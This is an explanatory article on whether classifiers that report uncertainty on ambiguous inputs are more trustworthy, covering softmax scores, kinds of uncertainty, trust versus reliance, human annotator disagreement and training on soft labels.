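# Does expressing uncertainty on ambiguous inputs make deployed classifiers more trustworthy?

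## What a classifier reports and when it deserves trust

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories. Email services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, hospitals use them to flag scans that may show a tumour, and social media companies use them to find posts that break their rules. Most are neural networks, which developers train on many examples that people have labelled. An input is ambiguous if competent, attentive people label it differently given the information available. For example, a blurred photograph may look like a cat to one careful viewer and a dog to another.

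A classifier can give an ambiguous input a single label, in the same form it uses for an easy one. It can also express uncertainty by attaching a confidence score, listing several labels or passing the case to a person. Whether this makes the classifier more trustworthy depends partly on what its internal numbers mean and partly on what "trustworthy" means.

### From scores to a label

For each input, a neural classifier first computes one raw score per category. These raw scores, or logits, can be any size, positive or negative. A function named softmax then turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

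p(class k) = e^(score k) / sum of e^(score j) over all classes j

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph raw scores of 1.70 for cat, 1.25 for dog and 0 for fox. Raising *e* to each score gives roughly 5.5, 3.5 and 1, which add up to 10. Dividing each by that total gives the final numbers, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10.

A decision rule then reduces the three numbers to one label. The most common rule picks the label with the highest number, which here is "cat". For yes-or-no questions, developers often set a threshold instead, and the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Vashistha and Farahi (2024) give the formula in *U-Trustworthy Models*. If only mistakes count, the threshold is the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. If missing a tumour is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a screening programme's threshold is 1/(1+9), or 0.10.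 A scan that scores 0.12 therefore gets the same "tumour suspected" label as one that scores 0.95.

A classifier's final numbers are not guaranteed to be accurate probabilities, though people tend to read them that way. Softmax makes any three scores sum to one, so a classifier with the labels cat, dog and fox divides 100% among them even for a photograph of a teapot. Developers have to check against real cases whether the classifier is calibrated, meaning that labels given at 55% are right 55% of the time.

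What a user learns about the cat photograph depends on how much of this reaches the screen.

| Form of output | What the user sees | What the user still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Single label | "Cat" | Whether the score was 0.55 or 0.99 |
| Label with confidence score | "Cat, 55%" | Whether the other 45% sits on one rival or several |
| All the scores | "Cat 55%, dog 35%, fox 10%" | Where the doubt comes from |
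| Set of labels | "Cat or dog" | Which of the two is likelier |
| Abstention | No label; a person takes the case | Which labels were in contention |

### Ambiguous or merely unfamiliar

A classifier may give a photograph a score of 0.55 for cat because the image is ambiguous or because the model has seen too few examples like it. If the photograph shows an animal at dusk, half hidden by a hedge, viewers may also split between cat and dog. Researchers call this uncertainty in the input aleatoric. A sharp picture of a hairless cat could get the same score if the training pictures contained only cats with fur, even though any viewer would recognise the animal. This uncertainty is called epistemic, and adding pictures of hairless cats to the training data would reduce it. Adding more dusk pictures would not resolve the ambiguity in the first photograph, because the hedge would still hide half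 the animal.

The right response depends on why an input is hard to classify. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, imagine a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If the patient has an implant, and the training images rarely showed one, the system should ask an expert, who will not be confused by the implant. If the image is of a familiar kind but holds too little information to settle the question, the system should give a reliable probability to help decide on further tests. If someone has uploaded a picture that is not an ultrasound, the system should refuse it and raise an alert.

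Softmax scores alone separate these cases poorly. Weiss and colleagues ran an ordinary classifier on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They inspected the 300 images with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the scores spread over the classes, and judged only 18 to be possibly ambiguous. The others included clear digits that the model had handled badly and images that were not proper digits. MNIST contains few ambiguous digits, so this proportion is a poor guide to other data, but the result shows that entropy can be high for reasons other than ambiguity.

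Unfamiliar inputs can also produce low entropy. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues trained networks on digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous, and then tested them on pictures of clothing. Entropy was high for the ambiguous digits. For the clothing it ranged from low to high, so a network may confidently classify a shoe as a 7. The entropy for the same picture could also differ between networks trained on the same data.

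Some detectors do better, but they tend to suit only one type of problem input. Weiss and colleagues compared 16 detectors by the probability that each gives a problem input a higher warning score than an ordinary one. Guessing would achieve 0.5. On the digits, softmax entropy achieved 0.97 for ambiguous inputs and 0.79 for invalid ones. A detector that measures how far an input lies from the training data achieved 0.98 for invalid inputs but 0.31, worse than guessing, for ambiguous ones.

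A more ambitious method tries to measure both kinds of doubt at once. Developers train several copies of a network from different random starting points and compare their answers. Take twenty copies. If all twenty score the photograph 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the doubt sits inside each copy, and the method counts it as ambiguity. If eleven copies put all their weight on cat, seven on dog and two on fox, the average is again 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, but now the doubt comes from the copies contradicting one another, and the method counts it as ignorance. In symbols:

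entropy of the average = average entropy of the copies + disagreement between the copies

The left-hand side is about 0.93 (using natural logarithms) whether the copies are unanimous or contradictory. It comes entirely from the average entropy when they are unanimous and entirely from the disagreement when they are contradictory.

The results are less clean with real networks. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) tried the method with five networks on photographs of faces, each with ten human votes on the emotion it showed. The ambiguity measure tracked disagreement among the voters (a rank correlation of 0.66), but the ignorance measure tracked it almost as well (0.59). They then mixed normal faces with corrupted images and set each method to reject 70% of the corrupted ones. A single confidence score accepted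 about 10% of the ambiguous but valid faces, and the ignorance measure accepted 18%. Despite this improvement, the ignorance measure still rejected more than four in five of the ambiguous faces it should have accepted.

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, found the same entanglement in five networks trained on photographs of objects and animals and tested partly on pictures of house numbers. The two measures rose together, and the scores for house numbers overlapped with those for valid but difficult photographs. Mathematically, disagreement among M copies can add at most log M to the entropy, and it adds nothing when all the copies make the same confident mistake. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), however, reports a design in which the ignorance signal follows the model's errors and the ambiguity signal follows human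 disagreement, though the ambiguity signal does so only where the data include labels that record the disagreement. Partial separation therefore looks achievable, at least with the right data, but a clean split looks unlikely for most systems in use.

Some cases cannot be classed cleanly as ambiguity or ignorance, even in principle. Suppose an ultrasound image shows a shadow that could be a cyst or a tumour. Radiologists disagree about it, and would still disagree after seeing a million more ultrasound images, so the uncertainty looks like ambiguity. But it also looks like ignorance, because a single biopsy would settle the question. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that there is uncertainty that no amount of the usual data can remove but one observation of another kind can. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable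 LLMs* (2025) makes the related point that a coin toss stops looking like pure chance once somebody knows the coin's full physical state. The definition of an ambiguous input covers these cases by including the words "given the information available". The shadow is ambiguous for a radiologist who has only the image, but not for one who also has the biopsy result.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that researchers use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more quantities than two terms can cover. It proposes starting from the decision someone has to make and measuring uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available choice. If the scores for the cat photograph are sound, someone who needs the exact species and picks "cat" should expect to be wrong 45% of the time. With the same three scores, an animal shelter that only needs to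 know whether the animal is a pet or wild should expect to be wrong 10% of the time.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Reliance is what people actually do with a system's output, whatever they say about it. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and means that relying on its output for a given task is warranted. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) stress that trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other. People may trust a bad model because its interface looks polished, or fail to trust a good one. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. In principle, one can test for this by making the model worse and seeing whether trust falls.

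People can rely on a tool without trusting it or judging its answers well. A nurse may distrust a tool but have to use it anyway. A colleague may accept every answer from a tool that is right 95% of the time, and do well, without ever telling a good answer from a bad one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, reserves the term "appropriate reliance" for people who can distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice and who act on the difference. Trust ratings do not measure whether people do this.

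For uncertainty, the sense of trust that matters is justified reliance, which is always relative to a task. Vashistha and Farahi put it as "B is trustworthy to do X", where B is a model and X a task. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of research from two AI ethics conferences, found the concept of trustworthiness contested, with justified reliance as one theme among several. Some philosophers would object to talk of trusting a classifier at all. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) draws on Annette Baier, who held that trust is reliance on another's good will, and a classifier has no good will. That may well be right about trust between people, but a hospital still has to decide whether following the tool's output is justified.

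A system can become more trustworthy while people trust it less. Suppose the staff of a clinic believe that their labelling tool is almost never wrong, when it errs one time in ten. The developers add an accurate warning to doubtful cases. The labels are as good as before, and the staff can now see which ones are more likely to be wrong, so relying on the tool is better justified. But they now see warnings every day, and they rate the tool lower than they did. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, argues that good information should lower trust whenever a model is worse than its users supposed. He thinks a rise in trust means little unless the experimenter knows how good the model is, and he wants experiments to vary the model's quality on purpose.

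Trust can also fall too far, so that people avoid a tool that would have helped them. Something similar happens between people. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people were trusted less because they disclosed that they had used AI. Those experiments didn't test classifiers that report doubt, so they show only that honesty can reduce trust.

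### Three classifiers with the same accuracy

Users need to know what separates a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones, and overall accuracy doesn't show this. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right half the time, no better than chance, but reliably more accurate on some kinds of input than on others. A user who knows which kinds can justifiably trust some of its answers.

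Suppose three classifiers each make 10 errors in 100 cases. Classifier A gives only labels. Classifier B marks 20 of its answers as uncertain, including 8 of its 10 errors. Classifier C also marks 20 answers, chosen at random, which include 2 errors on average.

| Classifier | Errors among flagged answers | Errors among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | No flags | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| B | 8 of 20 (40%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) |
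| C | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

If a specialist rechecks the flagged answers and gets every one right, B's errors drop from 10 to 2 and C's from 10 to 8. A's errors would also drop to 8 if the specialist rechecked 20 cases chosen at random. C's flags are therefore no more useful than random selection, even though C expresses exactly as much uncertainty as B.

If C attached "90% sure" to every answer, flagged or not, the figure would still be correct on average, since 90 of its 100 answers are right. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* works through a similar case and the opposite one, in which a classifier is right on 80% of one half of its images and 20% of the other, but reports confidences of 0.9 on the first half and 0.7 on the second. These numbers are badly inflated, yet a cut-off at 0.8 separates the two halves perfectly. Vashistha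 and Farahi prove more generally that, for yes-or-no decisions based on a threshold, a model that ranks cases in the right order can do as well as any other, even if its numbers are wrong. But somebody has to find the right cut-off. A user who wanted 80% accuracy overall and trusted the inflated figures, which average 0.8, would accept every answer and be right half the time.

Of B's 20 flagged answers, 12 are correct. In a task with two possible labels, a user who treats each flag as a sign of error and reverses the label therefore turns 8 errors into 12 and ends with 14 in all, which is worse than using A. If the flagged cases are ambiguous, the specialist may also get 40% of them wrong, which leaves the total at 10. In an experiment described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), confidence scores changed which recommendations people accepted but didn't improve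 their decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI.

### The claim in four premises

The case for expressing uncertainty on ambiguous inputs therefore needs more than a classifier that expresses it. It rests on four premises.

1. Disagreement between human labellers marks real ambiguity in the input, and is not mostly carelessness or confusion about the instructions.
2. A model can report that ambiguity accurately, on inputs it has not met before.
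3. People make better decisions when they receive the report.
4. People's trust moves towards the level that the system warrants, whether that means up or down.

The second premise depends on the first, because a model that reproduces labellers' votes perfectly will flag the wrong images if those votes differ only because the labellers were bored. Even if both premises hold, they establish only that the output contains useful information. In *Yes, No, Maybe So*, a study plan for the US Department of Energy, Dreslin and Baweja (2025) aim for calibrated trust rather than high trust, and note that it is unclear how professional analysts use the uncertainty that an AI system reports. Even when people use that information well, they may not trust the right system. Staff who make fewer mistakes with B than with A may still rate B lower, and a clinic that chose its software by those ratings would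 buy A.

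## What disagreement between human labellers shows

The first premise is that an input is ambiguous when people label it differently. Split votes also have other causes. Most datasets make disagreement hard to study because developers usually collect a few votes per input and keep only the majority label. Much of the research on disagreement relies on two datasets that include every vote and have far more votes per input than usual.

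### Two datasets that keep every vote

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) built CIFAR-10H for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* by collecting human labels for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. They wanted low resolution because people make too few errors on sharp photographs for their labels to vary much. They paid 2,571 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to sort 200 images each into ten categories such as cat, dog, ship and truck. Workers had to pick one category and could not answer "don't know". After the researchers dropped 14 workers who failed attention checks, 511,400 judgements remained, about 51 per image.

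The second dataset, ChaosNLI, consists mostly of sentence pairs, each made up of a context and a statement. Workers judged whether, given the context, the statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, a task called natural language inference. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 judgements on each of 3,113 such pairs and 1,532 items from a related task. They chose sentence pairs on which only three of five earlier annotators had agreed, so ChaosNLI shows what disputed pairs look like but is little help in estimating how common they are.

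Nie and colleagues also measured carelessness. They mixed in clear examples, on which more than 95% of 50 earlier workers had agreed, and blocked anyone who got too many of them wrong. The remaining workers labelled about 92% of the clear examples correctly, so even a clear item may get up to eight mistaken votes in a hundred. In one item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Ninety-three workers chose "neither" and seven chose "definitely correct", and those seven votes could all be slips. In another, a person glides with a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. The workers split 50 to 50, which carelessness at that rate cannot explain.

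### Why people disagree

Each cause of disagreement calls for a different test.

| Cause | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Careless error | Someone misreads cents as dollars | Ask the same person again, or ask for an explanation |
| Unclear instructions | A photograph shows a cat and a dog, but the form accepts one label | Reword the task and see whether the votes change |
| Missing information | The context doesn't mention whether the headphones are playing | Supply the information and see whether the votes converge |
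| Differing values or background | "You're being ridiculous" offends one reader and not another | Follow each annotator across many items and compare groups |
| An input that fits two labels | In "a bird in a cage that can talk", the bird or the cage could be the talker | Allow several labels, or an "unsure" option |

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate careless errors from other disagreement. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs from ChaosNLI and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. They upheld 88.6% of their own. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if no annotator who had given it upheld any of their own explanations for it. This removed 129 of the 878 labels and left an average of 1.5 per pair, so at least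 a quarter of the pairs still had more than one. Annotators may have rejected some of their own explanations because reading the others' had changed their minds, rather than because they had made an error.

Annotators' explanations can also show that they are answering different questions. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) reports that annotators often judged the truth of different parts of the same statement. In the lecture *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision*, Gala says that annotators of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, answered differently when they picked out all the pictures of a given class than when they chose a class for a given picture. ImageNet also has separate categories for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which annotators can't tell apart however carefully they look. Gala quotes Aroyo and Welty's warning that very precise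 guidelines can force annotators into choices they don't believe in, which removes the disagreement without improving the labels.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) found no clear overall reduction in disagreement when labellers were given missing information. The study used 225 sentence pairs, each made up of a photograph's caption and a statement to judge. Five people judged each statement from the caption, and the same five later judged it from the photograph. Disagreement fell on 63 statements and rose on 85. The photograph replaced the caption, so it could settle the point in dispute but also raise a new one.

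Differences in values or background show up as patterns in each annotator's votes. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) describes a new annotator who marked 67% of items as stigmatising, while two experienced colleagues marked 30% and 25%. The gap is too large to be explained by random slips. The newcomer may have held a broader view of stigma or misread the guidelines. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical model that estimates how competent each annotator is and where whole groups consistently differ, so it can discount spam without treating every minority view as an error.

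An "unsure" option would help show which labellers were hesitant and which were confident. Weber-Genzel and colleagues offered "I don't know", and their annotators used it 331 times. ChaosNLI's workers were instructed to choose the best category even when they felt uncertain, so the 50–50 split over the parachute could come from a hundred hesitant people or from two confident groups who disagreed. Riedler and colleagues asked for confidence on a scale from one to six. It averaged about 5.4 when all five people agreed and still about 4.7 when they split three to two, which suggests that confident disagreement is common. Gala cautions that annotators' confidence is a noisy signal and depends heavily on what they already know.

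### How much of the disagreement is stable

If people disagree because they hold different views, each of them should give the same answer when asked again. *Consistency is Key* (2023) reports a test in which sixteen people labelled 50 disputed items from each of four language tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. People contradicted their own earlier label in 26% of cases, and two different people disagreed in 33%. The first rate would have been close to zero if everyone had held a fixed view, and the two rates would have been equal if everyone had chosen labels at random with the same probabilities. The result is much closer to the random case, even for offensive language (26% and 32%), where one might expect firm personal opinions.

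Even careful labellers may change their answers, though. Someone who sees both readings of the parachute sentence may choose one today and the other in two weeks. The group's split can stay the same even when individual answers change. Nie and colleagues cite an earlier study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, with 50 annotators, which found that disagreement on this kind of task was reproducible.

Other studies find that how consistently annotators repeat their own ratings depends on the task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale, and their ratings moved by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on average when they saw the same pair again. Even a shift that small can flip a yes-or-no label if the rating is close to the cut-off. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts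 for subjectivity. The second time, they agreed more with each other (a correlation of 0.68) than with their own earlier scores, so much of their first disagreement was evidently temporary. But they had disagreed strongly on many of these texts, and extreme scores tend to become less extreme on a second try, so some convergence was likely anyway.

*Consistency is Key* proposes using each annotator's consistency to work out why annotators disagree. If they disagree with one another but each stays consistent, the item is probably a matter of opinion. If they also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the annotators were careless. The idea is plausible, but the paper's test didn't support it. Two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and their judgements didn't match the pattern of the annotators' labels. On some tasks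 the two researchers barely agreed with each other.

A more elaborate attempt treats each label as a measurement. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write it roughly as follows:

label = f(shared meaning + personal interpretation, item difficulty, annotator's habits, momentary noise)

Chew and colleagues applied a model to the votes on explanations that Weber-Genzel and colleagues had collected. The judge's strictness mattered about as much as the item being judged (standard deviations of 1.08 and 0.97 on the model's scale). Certain annotators also consistently accepted each other's reasoning. The researchers take this as evidence that people interpret the sentences in lasting, individual ways, but only four annotators took part. They also warn that the same pattern would appear if specialists and novices each agreed among themselves, in which case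 one group might be wrong.

The first premise therefore holds in a limited form. A large split among many screened annotators is good evidence that an input is ambiguous, but a few dissenting votes are weak evidence. The votes alone seldom show why people disagreed.

### Is the annotator distribution the right answer?

Peterson and colleagues argue that a classifier should report the share of people who choose each label, which does not follow merely from the votes being sound. They reason that a classifier should do well on future images, so its scores should match the probability of each label given the image. Training on the majority label assumes that this probability is one for the winner and zero for every other label, which is false for a blurred picture. Developers cannot look up the true probabilities, so they have to rely on people, and the share of human votes is the natural estimate.

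"The probability of a label" can mean the probability that a person would choose it or the probability that it is true. Votes measure the first directly, but they estimate the second well only if people tend to choose the true label. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that the competing views cannot all be correct. In some cases they can be, and in others they cannot.

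A blurred photograph of a cat or a dog has a correct label, even if nobody can tell which it is. If 60 of 100 viewers vote "cat", 60% is a reasonable guess at the chance that it is a cat, because people know well what cats and dogs look like. But forcing viewers to choose can distort this guess, because votes split only when viewers differ. If every viewer thinks the animal is 60% likely to be a cat, all 100 will vote "cat", and the dataset will record none of their doubt.

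When some people find a comment offensive, there may be no fact about whether it is offensive beyond people's reactions. Chew and colleagues give the example of two annotators who consistently apply different thresholds to "You're being ridiculous". In such cases, the distribution of annotators' labels is the best candidate for the right answer, but only for a stated group of people. If 20 readers in 100 object, they could be scattered across the population or they could be every member of the group that the comment targets, and a moderator might want to treat these cases very differently. The minority may also know something that the majority doesn't. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, point out that sometimes only the targeted group recognises a coded insult. The other readers then don't object because they have missed the insult.

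A handwritten digit has a clearer answer. If someone writing a cheque meant 7, but 80 of 100 readers see a 1 and the other 20 see a 7, the majority label is wrong for the bank, which needs the digit the writer meant. The annotator distribution is better only because it gives 7 some probability, and even that 20% may be wrong. The bank needs the share of writers who meant 7 among all those who made a mark like this one, which could be 5% or 50%. For someone studying legibility, however, the votes are exactly right, because the aim is to learn what readers see.

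The skin lesion is the hardest case for Peterson and colleagues' argument, because the votes can be far from the true probability of disease and the error can do harm. Suppose 1,000 lesions look alike, and four doctors in ten would call each of them cancer. If biopsies find cancer in 100 of them, the probability of disease is 10%. A classifier that reports 40% matches the doctors' votes exactly but gives the patient four times the true risk. The doctors needn't have made a mistake, since they may sensibly vote "cancer" for a lesion that is probably harmless because they fear missing a real cancer.

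Developers should therefore estimate the probability of disease from biopsy results where these exist. The doctors' disagreement can still help identify lesions that cannot be diagnosed from a photograph, and there may be many of these. Gala cites a check of 504 images from a skin-disease dataset in which a dermatologist judged 69% to be diagnostic of the labelled condition, 3.4% to be wrongly labelled, and 19% to need further tests. However, biopsies are costly and intrusive, and doctors mostly perform them on lesions they already suspect, so the results may not represent ordinary lesions.

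### What a handful of annotators misses

Most datasets have nothing like 100 votes per input. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, give three to five as the usual number. Suppose that 70% of people would choose one label for an input and 30% another. The chance that three random annotators all agree is 0.7³ + 0.3³, or 37%. In general, for a share p and n annotators, it is

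pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

| How people would split | 3 annotators agree | 5 agree | 10 agree | 20 agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 25% | 6% | 0.2% | almost never |
| 70/30 | 37% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90/10 | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

The majority label can also be wrong. On the 70/30 input, the majority will favour the less popular label 22% of the time with three annotators and 16% with five. When Nie and colleagues collected 100 new votes on pairs that had originally split three to two, the majority label changed on 25% of the pairs from one source and 32% from the other.

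Small panels can also make clear inputs look ambiguous. If each annotator mislabels 8% of clear inputs, roughly the rate that Nie and colleagues observed, at least one of five will dissent on 34% of them. A four-to-one vote may therefore come from an ambiguous input or from a clear one that one annotator mislabelled.

Annotators can disagree on inputs that earlier annotators labelled unanimously. In a pilot study, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels for each of 100 pairs on which all five original annotators had agreed. The average entropy was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the disputed pairs from the same source. It would have been zero if the new labels had been unanimous. Some of that 0.31 must come from careless labelling. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* likewise found that labels varied on 12 pairs that had full agreement in the original data.

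The number of annotators needed depends on the purpose. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained classifiers on random subsets of ChaosNLI's votes. About ten votes per pair gave most of the available improvement in matching the overall spread of opinion, but the classifiers needed 20 to 50 to learn which pairs were ambiguous, an ability that useful warnings depend on.

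Adding votes from the same few people helps less than it seems to, because each person brings the same habits to every item. Pandita and colleagues simulated a comparison between two models, one deliberately made worse, on ratings of toxic comments. Detecting the difference in accuracy took 500 ratings when they ignored who had given each rating, but 2,500 when they accounted for the same people having rated whole batches of comments.

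### Whose votes the data record

A larger panel can still leave people out. Mechanical Turk workers labelled both CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI, and the four annotators in *VariErr NLI* were master's students and one of the researchers. Who is left out probably matters little for pictures of ships and trucks, but it matters a great deal for offensive comments. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos examined four datasets on toxicity and hate speech and found that annotators' gender and race consistently explained part of the polarisation in their votes.

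A large total number of annotators can hide this problem. One of those datasets, a collection of social media comments, has 17,280 annotators but only about five per comment. Many of its comments were polarised in a way that Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos could not trace to any possible grouping of the people who rated them. They suspect that the relevant group was missing from the panel. The small panels may also explain the result, because their measure needs at least three people in a group, and five people cannot form two such groups. Annotators were recruited more deliberately for datasets such as DICES, in which 123 people of varied backgrounds rated every one of 350 conversations, and D3code, whose 4,309 annotators come from 21 countries.

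Labelling software can also reduce the disagreement that a dataset records. To save time, many tools now show annotators a model's suggested label, and people who see the same suggestion may converge on it. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, tested this with 18 annotators, who marked events in 30 surveillance-style videos and labelled them normal or abnormal. Each annotator had suggestions for half of their videos. The suggestions cut average annotation time by 23% and raised agreement between annotators from 0.62 to 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

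The annotators converged mostly on when events began and ended. The entropy of the event labels hardly changed (1.18 without suggestions, 1.17 with them), and that of the normal-or-abnormal labels fell slightly, from 0.64 to 0.60. The annotators accepted only 24% of the suggestions unchanged and relabelled half, so they weren't simply clicking "accept". But they never deleted one, which suggests they worked within the structure the model proposed. Gutiérrez and colleagues consider the study too small to rule out a subtler influence on the labels.

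*KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) leaves several image datasets out of its analysis of where people draw boundaries, because their annotators used automated proposals, which would make it impossible to isolate human variation. This requires knowing which datasets used such proposals, and Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, suggests a way to check. An expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's function, then repeated the work months later. The expert cut the texts in nearly the same places but labelled the segments differently, whereas language models were more consistent with their own earlier runs. Shvets proposes being suspicious of supposedly human labels that are as consistent as a model's. The study had only one human reader, so this is only a lead, but if it holds, unusually consistent labels are sometimes a reason to trust a dataset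 less.

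## Training a classifier on the spread of human labels

The second premise is that a classifier's scores can accurately reflect ambiguity in inputs outside its training data. The most direct way to achieve this is to train on all the human labels for each input, including the minority ones. Researchers have done this with photographs, sentences and handwritten digits, and the classifiers' scores move closer to the distribution of human labels.

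### Hard and soft targets

Suppose 100 people label the photograph of the animal behind the hedge, and 60 choose cat, 30 dog and 10 fox. A developer who keeps only the majority label trains the network on a hard label, which puts 100% on cat. A developer who keeps the votes trains it on a soft label of 60%, 30% and 10%. The procedure is otherwise the same:

1. The network processes the photograph and produces its scores, say 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10.
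2. A formula called the loss turns the gap between the scores and the target into a single number.
3. An algorithm slightly adjusts the network's internal weights in the direction that makes this number smaller.
4. The algorithm repeats these steps for thousands of photographs, usually going through the whole collection many times.

With the usual loss, the adjustment to each raw score depends only on the network's output minus the target. With the hard label, the differences for cat, dog and fox are −0.45, +0.35 and +0.10, so training raises cat and lowers the other two until cat reaches 100%. With the soft label, the differences are −0.05, +0.05 and 0, so training shifts a little probability from dog to cat and stops at 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% fox.

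The usual loss is cross-entropy. If p is the target and q the network's output, then

cross-entropy = − sum of p(class) × log q(class) over all classes

The term −log q(cat) is small if the network gave cat a high probability and large if it gave a low one, so it measures how surprising the label "cat" would be. Cross-entropy is the average surprise over all the votes. A hard label counts only the winner, so if cat wins, the formula reduces to −log q(cat).

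Some of that surprise is unavoidable, because even someone who knew the exact split could not say how the next person would vote. This unavoidable part is the entropy of the votes:

entropy = − sum of p(class) × log p(class)

For 60/30/10 it is 0.90 (using natural logarithms), compared with 0 for a unanimous vote and 1.10 for an even three-way split. The rest is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far the network's output is from the votes:

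KL divergence = cross-entropy − entropy = sum of p(class) × log [p(class) / q(class)]

It is zero only when the output matches the votes exactly. The table compares three possible outputs for the photograph.

| Output (cat, dog, fox) | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the soft label | KL divergence from the votes | Entropy of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
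| 60%, 10%, 30% | 0.51 | 1.12 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.02 | 1.85 | 0.96 | 0.11 |

All three outputs lead to the label "cat", so they have the same accuracy. The third output scores best against the hard label, and the first two tie, although the second has dog and fox the wrong way round. Against the soft label, the first output scores best. Entropy alone wouldn't reveal the mix-up either, because it measures how spread out the scores are, not which labels have the higher scores.

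KL divergence gives a different number if p and q are swapped. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, prefer the version above because it heavily penalises a network that gives almost no probability to a label some people chose. Both versions reach zero only when the output equals the votes, so they are wrong to write that the reversed version would be smallest for an output of 100% cat.

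A network trained only on majority labels still learns some ambiguity, even though those labels don't record split votes. Suppose a dataset contains many blurred animals, and the majority chose cat for some and dog for others. If the network can't tell these pictures apart, it minimizes its loss by giving both labels some probability.

Single labels can preserve the whole split in human votes if the developer doesn't fix them in advance. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) drew one vote at random for each image on each pass through the training data, so the photograph above would count as a cat in about 60% of the passes. The paper proves that the expected loss is the same as with the soft label. On CIFAR-10H, the photograph collection with about 51 votes per image, the two methods had nearly equal losses against the full set of human votes (0.505 and 0.510), compared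 with 0.728 for majority labels. Developers lose the information when they discard the minority votes, and using single labels instead of percentages makes little difference if those votes are kept.

### The first results

Peterson and colleagues trained eight network designs on CIFAR-10H, once with the original hard labels and once with the human soft labels. They expected soft labels to help most on pictures unlike the training data, since learning that a deer can look like a horse should help a network classify animals it wasn't trained on. On 50,000 other photographs from the same source, soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%. On a set less like the training data, in which an ibex counted as a deer and a zebra as a horse, they raised it from 49.4% to 51.4%.

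The effect on confidence was larger. Cross-entropy against the correct labels fell by 29% on the first set and 38% on the second. The networks trained on soft labels were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right, which is what a user would want.

The paper also reports more resistance to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image, calculated to make a network fail. After a simple attack, networks trained on soft labels had about half the loss of those trained on hard labels, and five of the eight designs were more accurate with soft labels. A stronger attack that repeats the calculation many times reduced accuracy to 0% with hard labels and 1% with soft ones. Soft labels made this attack slower to succeed, but they are a weak defence.

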